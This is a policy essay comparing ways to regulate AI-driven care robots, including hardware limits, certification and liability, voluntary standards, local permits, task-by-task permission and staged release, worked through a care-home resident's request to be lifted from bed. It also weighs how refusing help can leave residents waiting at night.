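Vermeer and colleagues at RAND propose limiting what a robot can do. They borrow cybersecurity's principle of "least functionality", which holds that a hijacked or faulty system can do less damage if it has fewer functions. A robot would start with the minimum its job requires, and regulators would ask for a justification of every addition, including sensors, joints, motor strength and computing power. For example, a robot that carries drinks needs to lift only a few kilograms, so its designers would choose motors far too weak to lift an adult.

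They would also favour specialised designs over general ones and ban some combinations of abilities. They want to bar civilians from having armed, generally capable robots run by human-level AI. Robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing for such an AI might face bans in sensitive places or close regulation elsewhere. For elder care, Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting a robot's range of motion and grip strength so that it can't pinch someone during a lift. Engineers would have to set the grip limit carefully, since a grip too weak to bruise a resident may also be too weak to hold her if she starts to fall.

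Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, broad restrictions that would not hurt economic competitiveness, so they would usually restrict a robot only in particular settings. They also expect problems with enforcement. Governments and companies would first have to agree that a ban was necessary. Malicious builders would ignore it, law-abiding companies might follow its wording but defeat its purpose, and inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots.

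The seriousness of that last problem depends on what the inspectors are looking for. If one inspector can check five robots a day on 220 days a year, about 90 inspectors could check 100,000 robots annually. They would easily spot a pair of hands or an oversized motor, but a company could change a software limit the day after the inspection. Hardware limits are therefore easier to enforce, though an owner who later finds a good use for the missing ability has to buy another machine.

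Some critics would give up on humanoids in favour of machines built for one purpose. David Brandt, chief technology officer of a Danish company that sells robot arms, makes this case in Universal Robots' *Beyond human imitation*. His company would gain if customers agreed with him, but his arguments can be checked. One concerns reliability. He compares a humanoid that has about 200 joint movements with an industrial arm that has six. If each had a 99.9 percent chance of working through a month, and failures were independent, all six would keep working 99.4 percent of the time and all 200 only 82 percent. (Many current humanoids have closer to 40, which would give 96 percent.)

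Brandt also addresses falls, using ISO 13849-1, a standard that grades machine safety functions from *a* to *e* by how rarely they fail dangerously. He concludes that the function keeping a humanoid upright needs at least grade *c* in a controlled setting where a fall would do little harm, and grade *e* where a fall could badly injure someone. Grade *e* means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. A care home full of frail people needs grade *e*. Brandt thinks few humanoid makers, if any, can support their claims about stability.

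These are good arguments against two legs and many joints, but not against a wide range of tasks. A wheeled robot with two simple arms would avoid most of both problems. But many care homes already have a purpose-built machine for getting residents out of bed, a hoist that lifts them in a sling while a carer operates the controls. Specialised machines are less suited to the small, unpredictable jobs that fill the rest of a carer's day.

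In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026), who are mostly academics, also doubt the case for giving robots a human shape. They find few real uses for humanoids so far, with exceptions such as moving bins and working with autistic children. They want safety assessments to cover the whole application rather than just the robot's body, as OSHA's method for industrial robots does. They also raise the question of dignity, since some older people who live alone have found robot companions infantilising. A resident might prefer a carer with a hoist even if the robot were safer, and most of the other proposals don't specify how anyone would ask her which she prefers.

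### Certificates and clear liability

Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to require every robot with advanced AI to pass safety tests and earn a certificate before public use. The manufacturer would publish a "model card" describing how it trained the system, how the system scored on safety tests, where it should operate and what safeguards it has. Lawmakers could then ban the system's use outside those settings. Auditors would check the manufacturers. The requirements would be stricter for riskier robots, so a children's toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine.

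Perlo and colleagues argue that regulators know where to test cars, which mostly stay on roads, but that no certification process covers the range of places robots may enter, such as homes, shops and schools. They think it is unrealistic to expect the laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate such machines. They suggest that either a national laboratory within a government AI safety institute or private companies could do it, but they don't choose between the two.

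Whether good tests exist matters more than who runs them. A certificate based on a fixed list of tasks is weak evidence of how a robot will handle a request that isn't on the list, and the next software update could make the certificate out of date. Sinha and colleagues therefore want robots to be evaluated continuously, as is standard for self-driving cars, rather than once.

Perlo and colleagues also want the law to settle in advance who is liable when a robot acts by itself. Liability could fall on the person who gave the instruction, the software developer or the hardware manufacturer, and it is harder to assign when a new model runs on an old body. They point to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes on legal liability in place of a driver while the car drives itself. With a similar rule for robots,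 an injured resident would know whom to sue, and the company would have a strong reason to block lifting until it trusted the robot to do it.

To support such claims, they want robots to carry "black boxes" that record sensor data and, if possible, the robot's reasoning in the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge that the recordings would give hackers more data to steal. They also warn that relying too much on existing product-liability law could keep useful robots off the market, because manufacturers can't predict how courts will apply it to autonomous machines. Compensation also comes only after someone has been hurt.

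### Voluntary standards and local permits

Perlo and colleagues consider whether the market could make robots safe without new rules, since a manufacturer might win customers with a reputation for safety. They expect the pressure to sell quickly to weaken that incentive. Parts of the industry want a lighter approach than theirs. Agility Robotics' *Safeguarding America’s Humanoid Future* asks the US government to prioritise voluntary standards "rather than prescriptive regulation". The company argues that humanoids already do commercial work and that federal policy should make them cheaper and easier to adopt. Agility sells humanoids, so it has a commercial interest in light rules, and the same paper asks for tariffs, tax incentives for buyers and government purchasing.

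Perlo and colleagues make a better argument for industry standards than Agility does. They support standards because engineers can revise them faster than lawmakers can revise a law, but they want compulsory certification as well. Voluntary standards alone are not enough for the resident in bed, because a company could follow every standard for a robot that serves drinks without showing that the robot can lift her safely.

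In August 2026, the board of supervisors of San Mateo County, California, adopted a resolution to draft a permit system that could make the county the first to require companies to pay for permits before bringing humanoid robots into the workplace, according to the local broadcaster KQED. Ray Mueller, the board member behind the plan, wants each robot to have an emergency kill switch and a trained person on site supervising it at all times. He would refuse permits to robots with active recalls or a pattern of catastrophic failure, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026).

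Of the measures in Mueller's proposal, a trained person in the room would help the resident most but would also be the most expensive. The kill switch could hurt her if somebody pressed it while the robot was lifting her. Because the plan applies to humanoids, a wheeled robot with equally strong arms might not need a permit, depending on how the county defines "humanoid".

*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) would avoid that problem by sorting robots and AI agents into three classes based on how deeply they are integrated into people's lives. More deeply integrated systems would face stricter duties. But a robot that already chats with residents every day might well stay in the same class when it started lifting them.

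### Permission task by task

Another approach is to let a robot do only tasks that have passed review, even if it is capable of more. The most detailed version for robots is *ARC*, from the company Wybe Labs, which also develops the certification and permission schemes that *ARC* recommends. *ARC* centres on the difference between the tasks a robot could do and those it is permitted to do. Each permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site. A robot can get permission only after its AI model passes safety tests and an independent body assesses the complete robot. The site operator and a named responsible person then authorise the work.

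*ARC* works through the example of a robot that delivers meals in a care home. The robot starts under supervision. To qualify for more autonomy, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at that site with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. A minor injury or a near miss suspends the permission automatically. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. *ARC* presents these thresholds as informed proposals that nobody has yet validated with data.

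Helping a resident out of bed would count as physical assistance, which *ARC* would never allow a robot to do without live supervision, however good the robot's record. The robot might reduce the strain on the carer's back, but the carer would still have to be there.

The robot would need live supervision, because 400 hours of testing is not much evidence. If a lift takes five minutes, 400 hours covers 4,800 lifts. If nobody is injured in any of them, the rule of three puts the injury rate below about one in 1,600. A home where 40 residents each need lifting twice a day does 1,600 lifts in 20 days, so a robot could pass the test and still injure somebody about every three weeks.

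Those 400 hours would take one carer ten working weeks. Ten classes of task would take one person about two years, and the next care home would have to start again. Broader classes would take less time, but a class called "helping residents move" could hide the dangers of fully lifting a resident, because it would also include hundreds of cases of steadying someone by the elbow.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a check each time somebody makes a request. Before starting, the robot's software would verify that:

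- the robot is suited to the task and in working order
- the surroundings are suitable
- any required supervisor is present
- a fallback is available
- the safety evidence still applies

It could then allow the task, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For example, even with permission to lift, a robot would refuse if a pressure sensor in its hand had failed.

Yang and colleagues also propose six levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5. A level would apply to a particular robot doing a particular task under stated conditions, and assessors could lower it if the evidence expired. Yang and colleagues describe the levels as a tool for analysis and leave it to each field to set thresholds.

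Task permissions work only if the robot recognises which task it is doing. Suppose it is putting a cup of tea on the bedside table when the resident grabs its arm to pull herself up. The robot had permission to serve the tea, but it is now supporting part of her weight. *ARC*'s procedure for unexpected situations is to secure any held object, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, call the responsible person and wait. That works when the robot is only holding a tray, but if it withdraws its arm from the resident, she falls. Yang and colleagues recognise that a robot supporting a person may need to provide stable support or hand over to a human instead of stopping. So even a robot permitted only to serve drinks needs some ability to steady a person, which conflicts with RAND's preference for motors no stronger than the job requires.

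### Staged release

Waymo chooses to expand its driverless service in stages, but a regulator can also set the limits. The US road-safety agency NHTSA can let carmakers temporarily sell a limited number of vehicles that don't comply with its standards, mainly so they can test new technology. A robot maker could similarly enable lifting in ten care homes before offering it to 1,000.

Yang and colleagues propose adapting staged deployment to robots. Their cycle is to validate the robot, deploy it, monitor it, diagnose problems, restrict or update it, and validate it again. They caution that driving is only a partial model, because general-purpose robots take open-ended instructions, handle unfamiliar objects and have no way of stopping that is always safe. *ARC*'s step from supervised to earned permission is a staged release within a single site. GAO suggests "regulatory sandboxes", in which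 regulators and developers would explore safeguards and certification methods together.

The NHTSA exemption makes sense only because US cars must meet binding safety standards. US law sets no such standards for robot behaviour, so a company needs no exemption and could enable lifting in every home at once. Perlo and colleagues also point to AV STEP, a proposed US programme in which approved makers of self-driving cars would share details of their simulations, intended settings and oversight. They think the programme could extend to robots, but it is unclear which agency would run a version for robots.

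Staged release has an advantage over permission at each site because a company can pool the results. Ten homes with 400 hours each would produce 48,000 lifts. If none caused an injury, the injury rate would probably be below one in 16,000 lifts, a tenth of the limit that could be set from a single home's results. But staged release relies on the first homes resembling the rest, and it exposes their residents to the early risk, including some who may be unable to consent because of dementia.

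### What happens at the bedside

The table applies each approach to the resident's request.

| Approach | Who decides | On what evidence | Main cost | If the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of each step (GAO) | A carer, on the spot | What the carer sees, and live data | A carer's time for every lift | The carer can intervene, but perhaps not in mid-lift |
| Least functionality (RAND) | Designer and regulator, before sale | Whether the robot's job requires lifting | A robot that can't help even when it would be useful | Correcting an overly strict limit takes new hardware |
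| Certification and liability (Perlo and colleagues) | A testing body, before sale | Tests for the declared uses | Tests, audits and delay | Every certified robot may repeat the mistake; the liable company pays |
| Voluntary standards (Agility) | Manufacturer and care home | Whichever standards they follow | Little at first | The resident may have to sue |
| Purpose-built machine (Universal Robots) | The care home, when it buys a hoist | The hoist's own tests and record | A separate machine and a trained carer | The harm is limited to one kind of task |
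| Task permission (*ARC*) | Site operator and a named person | Tests and supervised hours at that site | Ten weeks of supervision per class of task | The robot loses its permission after the harm |
| Staged release (Yang and colleagues) | The company, and a regulator if the law requires one | Results from the first homes | Slow expansion | Harm stays within a few homes, if someone notices it |

The people making these decisions have different incentives. An understaffed care home and a manufacturer that wants to sell robots both gain from saying yes. A regulator is likely to be blamed if a robot drops a resident, but not if a resident falls because no robot was allowed to help her. *ARC* has an independent body assess the robot but leaves the final permission to the site operator, who has the most to gain from granting it. It would be sensible to add an outside reviewer for the riskiest tasks.

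Several of the approaches would work well together. The law could specify which company is liable, a testing body could certify lifting separately from serving drinks, and the care home could still require a carer to be present. The company could release the lifting function to a few homes first and, if a fault appeared, withdraw the function from every robot overnight, which is much easier than recalling motors. Combining the approaches would also mean paying for each of them, and for a single task like lifting, a hoist may well be cheaper.

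At the first request, nobody has certified the lift or given permission for it, so under the stricter approaches the robot should decline and call a carer. *ARC* gives a similar example of the right behaviour, in which a resident asks a robot for her insulin. The robot politely refuses, alerts the nursing staff and records the request, without upsetting her.

Refusing to help a resident is safe if a carer arrives within a minute or two. At night, with one carer for 40 residents, the resident might wait half an hour and then try to stand up by herself. *ARC*'s thresholds are based on interventions and incidents during the robot's work, but not on falls by people it has declined to help. A care home could also record those falls and how long each resident waited. Without such records, a regime that makes the robot refuse too often will look safer than it is.
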